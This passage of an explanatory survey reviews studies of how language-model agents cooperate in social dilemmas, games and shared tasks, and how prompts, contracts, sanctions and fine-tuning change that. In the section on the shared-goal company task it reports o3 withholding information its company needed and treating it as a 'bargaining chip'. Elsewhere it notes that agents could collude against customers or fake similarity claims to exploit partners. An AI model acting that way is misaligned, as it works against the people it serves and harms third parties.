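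If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), up to the lake's capacity. The stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the group can safely catch up to half of what is there. With a full lake, that means 50 tons, or 10 per person. Fishermen who each catch 10 tons a month get 120 tons each over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average and nothing afterwards.

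The universalisation prompt adds one sentence to each fisherman's memory: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". F is the sustainable amount at the time, which is 10 tons per person when the lake is full. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all twelve months, without and with the added sentence. It leaves out the old Llama 2 models, which nearly always failed. (The paper labels one row of the universalisation results GPT-4, but the improvements it lists only fit the baseline of GPT-4 Turbo.)

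| Model | Fishing | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 72B | 0 → 60 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 110B | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 20 → 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 → 40 | 0 → 40 | 0 → 0 |
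| GPT-3.5 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 → 100 | 0 → 40 | 20 → 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 → 100 | 20 → 100 | 40 → 100 |

For these eleven models together, the number of surviving runs out of 55 rose from 12 to 39 in the fishing version, from 1 to 17 in the pasture version and from 4 to 21 in the pollution version. These are large effects for a single added sentence, though each model had only five runs per version in each condition. The gains also varied between versions for the same model. Llama 3 70B went from never surviving to always surviving in fishing and pollution, but didn't improve in pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and pollution versions are harder because they link two quantities, such as sheep and grass, but this wouldn't explain why Llama succeeded in one and failed in the other.

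Piatti and colleagues think most models fail because they don't foresee what greedy catches will do to the stock. Separate tests support this. When models had to choose a catch on their own, without discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource alive longer. Universalisation prompts state explicitly how greedy catches affect the stock.

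But the added sentence also states the exact amount of fishing at which the stock begins to shrink, and GPT-4o's results suggest that this matters. In the fishing version, GPT-4o survived every run even without the sentence, but it was too cautious and caught only 71 tons per person. With the sentence it caught 117, close to the maximum of 120. So the "moral" prompt made GPT-4o catch more fish, which makes sense if the model used the sentence as information about the limit. A common number may also make it easier for the group to agree. Discussion helped in general, since the stronger models overused the resource 22% more when they couldn't talk. One would have to test the moral question and the number in separate prompts to tell their effects apart.

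In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiments with three runs per setting. They confirmed that large models can sustain the fishery with or without universalisation, while smaller models fail without it. They also tested groups that combined different models and reported that a strong model can lead weaker ones to behave more like it.

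Universalisation has an obvious weakness: "everyone" may not go along. If four fishermen catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 60, the lake is empty. Piatti and colleagues tested something similar with GPT-4o, without the universalisation sentence. After three months, they added a newcomer whose prompt said to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The survival rate across the three versions fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the established group talked the newcomer into smaller catches, but we don't know whether universalisation would make a group more resistant or just easier to exploit. (Researchers have also turned universalisation into a formula for producing training examples.)

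### More reasoning, less giving

However, Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that GPT-4o cooperated less when prompted to reason more. They used a one-shot, four-player public goods game with a doubled pot, in which each player contributes either everything or nothing. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Having it work through five or six steps first lowered its contribution rate by about 60%, and with fifteen steps the rate was still only 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer, called reflection, lowered the rate by 58%.

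GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself. In one trial, the steps were to clarify the objective, analyse cooperation, analyse defection, compare the outcomes, and "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The last step assumes a selfish goal, so the extra reasoning may have introduced the idea that the model should look after itself, rather than revealed that contributing is a mistake.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies, again with 100 trials per game. Each cell shows the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning model's second.

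| Models | Dictator game: share given away (%) | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation (%) | Public goods game: cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The reasoning model gave or cooperated less in every case, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same model with thinking off and on, and cooperation hardly changed there. GPT-4o and o1 are different models, so their training may account for part of the difference, although GPT-4o's own drop in the multi-step test shows that reasoning can also have a large effect. Direct answers aren't always generous, since DeepSeek V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's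 dilemma even without reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether the models would pay to punish selfish players. When a player had wronged a third party, o1 punished that player in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o, and Gemini showed a similar drop. For DeepSeek and Claude, the effect depended on the game. Reasoning models have also declined to join groups that can sanction free-riders.

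Finally, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every possible mixture, for ten rounds of the public goods game. They didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be, only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o players kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, until their rates met somewhere below 50%. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in their own group, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall. The better reasoner thus had the opposite effect to the strong model in Curvo and colleagues' study, which had led its partners towards restraint.

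### How both results can hold

The simplest explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the move that serves its goal, which is free-riding in the one-shot public goods game and restraint in the fishery. In the public goods game, a selfish player who works out the payoffs will contribute nothing, because a player gets back only half of what they contribute. In the fishery, a player can work out that overfishing destroys next month's income. If the other four keep to 10 tons a month, emptying the lake at once yields 60 tons, while keeping to the limit all year yields 120.

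The content of the reasoning also matters. All the fishermen in GovSim, with or without universalisation, had to think step by step before naming a catch, and most still destroyed the fishery. They did better when given a specific fact about what happens if everyone takes too much. Similarly, social chain-of-thought has the model make a prediction about another player. Li and Shirado instead let GPT-4o choose its own reasoning steps, and in at least one trial it chose self-interested ones.

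The standard reason to defect in a one-shot game is that there are no future rounds, but *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, the journal version of Lorè and Heydari's study, describes GPT-4 using this same fact as a reason to cooperate with a friend. GPT-4 argued that a single choice shows how much the players trust each other, and that they would have no later chance to repair the damage from defecting. A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its move, but the example shows that longer reasoning doesn't have to end in defection.

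Universalising in a one-shot public goods game would favour contributing, since everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does. But it would give a selfish player no reason to contribute, because the other players could still keep their tokens. A selfish player would have a stronger reason if the others were likely to make the same choice as that player.

### Partners who decide alike

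Suppose two players think so similarly that they always make the same move. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, they then get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect. Even a player who cares only about points seems to do better by cooperating.

The argument can also work when the partner is similar but not identical. If the partner makes the same move with probability p and the opposite move otherwise, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Cooperating is better when p is greater than 2/3.

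The main objection comes from causal decision theory, in which a player judges an action by what it causes. The partner chooses separately, so the player's move can't change the partner's. The player can infer from their similarity whether the partner will probably cooperate or defect, but defecting earns one point more either way. Evidential decision theorists reply that a player's own choice is evidence of what a similar player will choose, and that the player should compare the results they would expect given each choice.

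Philosophers still disagree about this. For people the question is mostly theoretical, but two AI agents may run the same model. The case for cooperating is strongest for exact copies with identical inputs, because they will make the same move unless their outputs are random. It is weaker if we only know that two agents gave the same answers to 90% of some test questions. This doesn't show how often they would make the same move in this game, let alone that the partner would have chosen differently if the player had.

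In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ten times at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at somewhere between 60 and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed more gradually.

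Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every similarity level, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, but fell back to zero at higher levels, which neither decision theory would recommend. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every level and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Another language model classified the reasons and found that players often mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both. The argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations. Some models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker they couldn't influence, as causal decision theory does. Here again, reasoning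 can support cooperation if the prompt gives a premise that makes cooperation look profitable. Kundu and colleagues also quote an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

Kundu and colleagues formalized the argument. In their model, all players start with the same strategy. A player who considers switching assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the old strategy. The group is in equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching. With b = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. With b = 1, the players choose whichever common strategy is best for all. In the running example, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting expects b + 4(1 − b) points instead of 3, so mutual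 cooperation is an equilibrium if b is at least 1/3.

This is half the threshold of 2/3 that came from assuming that a partner who doesn't match does the opposite. So to decide what to do, a player needs to know not only the similarity score but also what a partner who doesn't match would do, and the models made different assumptions about this. The argument is harder to apply to larger groups, because everyone has to switch together. If b is 0.9 and the players' switches are independent, one other player goes along with probability 0.9, but three others all do so with probability only 0.73. In the experiments, too, similarity rarely produced cooperation among more than two players.

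Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, although a difference of 10% and a similarity of 90% should mean the same thing. Gemini, Grok and Qwen even cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. In later tests, Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were pure noise, and the choice of benchmark for calculating genuine scores made little difference. This makes similarity signals easy to abuse, since an agent that intends to defect could claim to be 90% similar to its victim.

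### Telling a model that it faces itself

A simpler prompt just names the partner. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, both players received 10 points and could contribute any number to a pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each contributed point returned only 0.8 points to the contributor, but if both players contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10. The prompt identified the partner either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name, in which case GPT-4o, for example, was told it was playing GPT-4o. That name was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B.

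Each player's prompt also told it to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or did neither. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told it was playing itself. In the first study, the prompts repeated the rules and the partner's name every round and required reasoning before the move. The second study reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and required only a number.

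| Model | Study 1: both collective | Study 1: both selfish | Study 2: both collective | Study 2: both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, players with the selfish instruction became more generous towards their supposed twins, and players with the collective instruction became less so. (One sentence in the paper says that contributions fell in both cases, but its table shows otherwise.) With neutral instructions, contributions rose by at most half a point. The argument from likeness predicts the increase among selfish players, since a selfish player who expects its twin to match its contribution should contribute. It doesn't explain the decrease among collective players, who may have had less room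 to go up than down. The repeated reminders may also have made some of them suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4 complained about the reminders, once counting a "SEVENTH reminder", but such remarks appeared in very few rounds.

Most of the effect disappeared in the second study. Long and Teplica changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasoning all at once, so we can't tell which changes mattered. If the models had to reason from the partner's name to its likely move, asking only for a number could have removed the effect.

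A shared model name is also weaker evidence than it seems that two players will decide alike. Two copies of GPT-4o may decide quite differently if one has a selfish instruction and the other a collective one, and the players in this experiment couldn't see their partner's instructions. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the partner to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the partner was the same model.

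## Changing the incentives and rules written into the scenario

A designer can add fines, contracts or other rules to the game that make cooperation the better choice even for a player that tries only to maximize its own points. This can produce the same cooperation rate as making the player kinder, but a model that cooperates because of a fine has no reason to continue when the fine is removed or when it predicts that it won't be caught.

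### How a rule can remove the temptation

In the running example, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The game then looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

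Cooperating now earns one point more whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice, and nobody pays if both cooperate. Economists call such a transfer a side payment. A fine of 2 points that goes to an outsider also works. Defecting then earns 2 points against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while cooperating still earns 3 and 0.

The contract has to be binding, and someone has to notice violations. If a defection is noticed with probability q, the expected penalty is 2q points, which is more than the one-point gain only if q is greater than 1/2. A selfish player who can hide most of its defections will sign the contract and defect anyway.

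A mediator is a third party who moves on behalf of players who delegate their decision. Suppose everyone knows that the mediator will cooperate for both players if both delegate, but will defect for a player who delegates alone. The row player's points are then:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 4 | 1 |

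Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 3 points instead of 1 if the other player delegates too. Nobody has to transfer points, but the players must trust the mediator to follow the announced plan.

When the same players meet repeatedly, the victim of a defection can retaliate in a later round, as a tit-for-tat player does. When partners change every round, reputation can support cooperation instead, because later partners who see the defector's record can retaliate. The record can mislead them, though, because a past defection may have exploited a cooperator or punished a defector. To tell which, they also need to know how the player's earlier partners had behaved.

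### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Each player therefore earns the most by naming a price one dollar below the other's, until both are down to $2.

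The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. With repetition and reputation, there was an 80% chance of another round, and players saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns at least as many points on average as defecting if the chance of another round is 50% or higher.

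With mediation and contracts, the models had to write the rules themselves. Each model proposed a mediator's plan or a contract, then voted for the proposals it approved of. The winning proposal applied to that game, but players could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or reject the contract.

The table shows the average score on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

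| Mechanism | All six players equally common | After the population adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

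The last column comes from a simulation in which the models didn't learn. It starts with equal shares of the six players and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of those that score above average against the current mix. Without a mechanism, this removes GPT-4o, the most cooperative player, and all players end up with lower scores. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same process favours players that cooperate reliably. Rankings can change as the mix of partners changes. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started second and finished second to last.

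The near-perfect scores suggest that if users kept switching to whichever of these models earned the most, they would end up with models that cooperate under these rules. Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work whether the rules would also work against a model trained specifically to exploit them.

They also prove that selfish players can sustain full cooperation under every one of these mechanisms. Where the game repeats, this requires a high enough chance of another round. For reputation based only on the partner's own record, the proof uses a weaker notion of equilibrium. The players follow an agreed plan, and if anyone deviates, everyone goes back to defecting. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject all contracts, so we can't predict the outcome from the theory alone.

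### Why reputation did so badly

Reputation did not work as it should have in theory, although people often cooperate with strangers who have a good record. The models punished a bad record, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A good record therefore benefited a player very little, which removed the incentive to build one.

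Many records were also bad from the start. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the two Gemini versions defected in 50 to 100% of first rounds with reputation. Scores fell further when players could also look up their partner's earlier partners, which should help them distinguish punishment from exploitation. The models may have had trouble using the longer history, which would fit with reputation working better when players saw fewer past rounds. Reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, even though that should have made a good reputation less valuable. If these results carry over to online markets, showing agents each other's ratings won't be enough to make them cooperate.

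### Who gains from a contract

Contracts produced the highest average, but the gains were uneven. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. A player can score that high only by collecting payments from other players or by defecting against cooperators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, well below its 0.86 with mediation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. An agent that represents a user in a negotiation could therefore help the group and still get its user a poor deal.

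Good contracts were fairly easy to write in some games and hard in others. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. In the trust game, only 50 to 67% of proposals from each model except Claude met this condition or even the weaker one of a Nash equilibrium. One good proposal was usually enough, because the models voted for it. Weak players were a bigger problem for mediation, since GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable", which looks more like a mistake than selfishness.

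The models gave mostly selfish reasons for cooperating, such as maximising their own payoff or playing an equilibrium strategy, as the prompt had asked. Tewolde and colleagues wanted to test self-interested models because nobody can make sure that every user or company will prompt or train its agent to be kind. The models cooperated in response to payoffs that the mechanisms had changed, and the same models defected when there was no mechanism.

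This is partly good news for someone who runs a marketplace for agents, because the rules can work without any knowledge of the agents' values. But the rules only cover actions that someone can observe and sanction, and only protect parties to the agreement. Two sellers could use the same kind of contract to fine whoever lowers prices first. In the traveller's dilemma, naming a high price even counts as cooperation, regardless of who has to pay it. Tewolde and colleagues mention collusion as a risk of their work.

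### Letting players punish each other

Contracts need someone outside the game to enforce them, but in many human groups the members enforce the rules themselves, at their own expense. *Corrupted by Reasoning* adapts an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without, and increasingly moved to the one with sanctions.

In the version for language models, seven players chose a group in each of 15 rounds and then contributed up to 20 tokens to its pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Players kept whatever they didn't spend.

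If all seven players are in the same group, someone who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens keeps those 20 but receives 20 × 1.6 / 7 ≈ 4.6 fewer from the pot, a net gain of about 15.4. If the other six each spend one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, so mild punishment is enough to make free-riding unprofitable when everyone takes part. But because punishing uses up a player's own tokens, each player would prefer to leave it to the others.

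| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions (%) | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70 | 30 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43 | 7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48 | 51 |
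| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 | 69 |

In the human experiment, participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and about 93% chose the group with sanctions by the end. All the ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly stayed out of the sanctioning group, and its stated reason was that, without sanctions, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

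But not all reasoning models avoided the sanctioning group. With medium reasoning, o3-mini always chose it, and the model contributed more as the amount of reasoning increased. The results for high reasoning and for o1-preview each come from a single run. The difference between o1-mini and Llama is large, but these results don't show that more reasoning always makes a model avoid sanctions.

Sanctions can also do more harm than good. With high reasoning, o3-mini earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three, so punishment can easily cancel out everything a group gains from contributions.

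It's hard to tell how much the sanctions contributed to cooperation. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the ordinary models gave at most half as many punishments as rewards, and GPT-4o gave almost no punishments. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, so the group gains nothing from it, although a player may contribute in the hope of receiving one. The players also chose their own groups, and GPT-4o mini contributed slightly more than GPT-4o though it chose the sanctioning group far less often. Measuring the effect of sanctions would require assigning the same model to each group at random.

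The prompts didn't instruct the models to maximise their own points, so these results are slightly better evidence of the models' own tendencies than Tewolde and colleagues' results are. Models that established stable cooperation appealed to fostering cooperation in their explanations 63 percentage points more often than models whose cooperation collapsed. This suggests that Llama and GPT-4o weren't just responding to the threat of punishment. A further check repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, using different game parameters and a prompt that presented the game as a story. The contrast between sustained cooperation and defection mostly remained, but a check on only two models doesn't rule out the strong effects of wording found elsewhere.

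If agents can choose whether to join a system with sanctions, those most inclined to free-ride may stay outside. An operator who relies on sanctions would probably have to make membership compulsory, and would also need to limit how much members can punish one another.

### When helping costs nothing

In all of these games, a selfish player has some reason to defect. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that reason. Ten copies of the same model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent started with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always had two open tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who had which piece. Agents could send unlimited requests and pieces without penalty, and they kept a copy of every piece they sent.

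An agent earned $10,000 for each task it submitted. Sending information to others didn't cost or earn it anything, and the prompt instructed all agents to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue. Agents gained nothing by withholding information, so this isn't a social dilemma. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits each task at once completed 204 tasks. The best model completed 161 and the worst 12.

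Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. One spelled out the protocol, telling agents to request all the information they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they were ready. Another paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of the value of a task. The third, the limited-information condition, hid public system messages, the other agents' revenues and each agent's own earlier private thoughts. The table shows the number of completed tasks.

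| Model | No change | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sharing | Limited information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

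The explicit protocol helped every model and was the best of the three changes for five of the eight. It turns a general goal into specific steps without changing any payoffs, so these models didn't need a selfish reason to share. The bonus worked best for o3, which almost tripled its output but still produced only half as much as the simple program. Limiting information helped some of the weaker models and seems to have hurt Claude, although Claude's results varied widely between runs. This condition removed three kinds of information at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

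### Unwilling or unable

A model can fail at this job because it doesn't share or because it organises its work badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program answered all requests, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini completed 92 to 95% as many tasks as the simple program. When the program sent all requests and the models only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, the same three completed less than 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more than 90%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini understood the job but withheld information.

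This is convincing for o3 but much less so for o3-mini. When requests were automated, the share o3-mini answered fell from about 95% to 77%, and it submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have, down from 95%. GPT-5 mini answered a larger share of requests than before, but its share of submitted tasks fell from 95% to 71%. The many automatic requests may have distracted these models from finishing their own tasks, a problem unrelated to withholding.

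Yadav and colleagues also searched the models' private thoughts for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's thoughts, 8% of GPT-5 mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one thought, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody in the company had anything to gain from bargaining.

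In another, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". But senders keep a copy of everything they send, so o3 may have misunderstood the rules. It may also have treated the job as a market out of habit. Both explanations seem at least as plausible as a wish to harm the group, and either way a clearer prompt could help. The explicit protocol raised o3's output by 83%, and the bonus raised it far more.

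The effect of the bonus doesn't necessarily show that o3 was selfish all along. A bonus makes sharing profitable, but the model can also infer from it that the company wants information shared. One could separate these effects by announcing that the same bonus will go to a third party instead of the sender. Without such a test, we only know that a small payment changed what o3 did.

A company whose agents all work towards the same goal can probably start with a clear protocol, which takes little effort and creates no new incentives. Paying agents for each message can encourage useless ones. With the bonus, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more pieces than others had requested but completed hardly any more tasks. The experiment ignored duplicate deliveries, so agents couldn't collect bonuses by sending the same thing repeatedly. Real systems would need a similar safeguard.

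### Mechanisms that exist only in the prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested mechanisms in more realistic stories. The researchers started with about 1,600 entries in a public collection of AI risks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to select the entries that involve several parties with interacting interests, turn them into two-player games and filter the results, which left 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The scenarios cover six types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken (also called snowdrift).

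Fifteen models played both sides of each scenario and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. (The figure was 62% in an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 2,009 scenarios.) This figure reflects coordination as well as cooperation, because in some of the games the players only need to pick the same option. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models averaged 47%, with individual results ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5.

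Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75% in these prisoner's dilemmas, although it almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment when there was no mechanism. The stories describe human consequences, while Tewolde and colleagues' prompt told the model to maximise its points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their benchmark's 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models likewise chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time on average. Selfish play in an abstract game therefore doesn't show that a model would ignore other people's welfare in a realistic one.

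Six of the models also played the scenarios with one of five mechanisms added: messages before the game, binding contracts, penalties for breaking an agreement, side payments, or a mediator who privately recommends a move to each player. All five raised these models' average share of socially best outcomes above the 62% they reached without a mechanism. Contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points, and the mediator raised it by 31. Averaged over the mechanisms, the gain ranged from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini, which already did well, to 31 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

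The mechanisms in *GT-HARMBENCH* consist only of text added to the prompt and differ from the ones that Tewolde and colleagues tested, so the results aren't enough to conclude that mediators work and contracts don't. Tewolde and colleagues' mediator moves for the players who delegate to it, following a plan that the models chose by vote, and a good plan makes delegating worthwhile even for a selfish player. The mediator in *GT-HARMBENCH* only recommends a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to follow a recommendation to cooperate, because defecting still earns more. The large gain may therefore come mostly from models following advice. That could be useful in practice, but a model that follows good advice might follow bad advice just as readily. Cobben and colleagues also wrote each mechanism in four styles, one of them heavily moral, so some of the improvement could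 come from the tone.

In Chicken, contracts and messages made the worst outcome, a crash, more common. Two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but they crash if neither does. A player who expects the other to swerve does best by driving straight. The models read in the added text that the other side would swerve, and both often went straight. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages.

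A binding contract to swerve would have made a crash impossible. The program didn't enforce the contract, so it only led each model to expect the other to swerve, which the model could exploit by driving straight. The same could happen if a company writes in its agents' prompts that all parties have agreed to certain rules, but has no system to check or enforce them. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced agreement leaves the temptation to defect in place, and in a game like Chicken it can make defecting more attractive.

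## Supervised fine-tuning on cooperative examples

Unlike prompts, fines and contracts, supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model can behave differently even when the prompt doesn't mention cooperation. But someone first has to decide the right answer to each example. One group of researchers calculated the right move from an economic formula, and that move is sometimes to defect. Another had a cooperative model write speeches in favour of cooperating, all of which end with a vote to cooperate. The two datasets therefore teach quite different behaviour.

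### A formula for "What if everybody did that?"

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained a self-interested version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to maximise its own expected points, and a universalising version to also consider what it would earn if the other player acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues had put this moral test into a prompt, whereas here it is part of a formula. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed this kind of universalising agent in 2013 and named it *homo moralis*, in contrast to the self-interested *homo economicus*.

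For a single simultaneous move, the formula is simple. If the agent plays a, the other player plays b, and π(a, b) is the agent's payoff, the agent maximises

(1 − k) · π(a, b) + k · π(a, a).

The first term contains the actual payoff and the second the payoff if the other player had made the same move. The weight k runs from 0, for a purely self-interested agent, towards 1. In the running example, the two moves have these values:

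| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3(1 − k) + 3k = 3 | 0(1 − k) + 3k = 3k |
| **Defect** | 4(1 − k) + 1k = 4 − 3k | 1(1 − k) + 1k = 1 |

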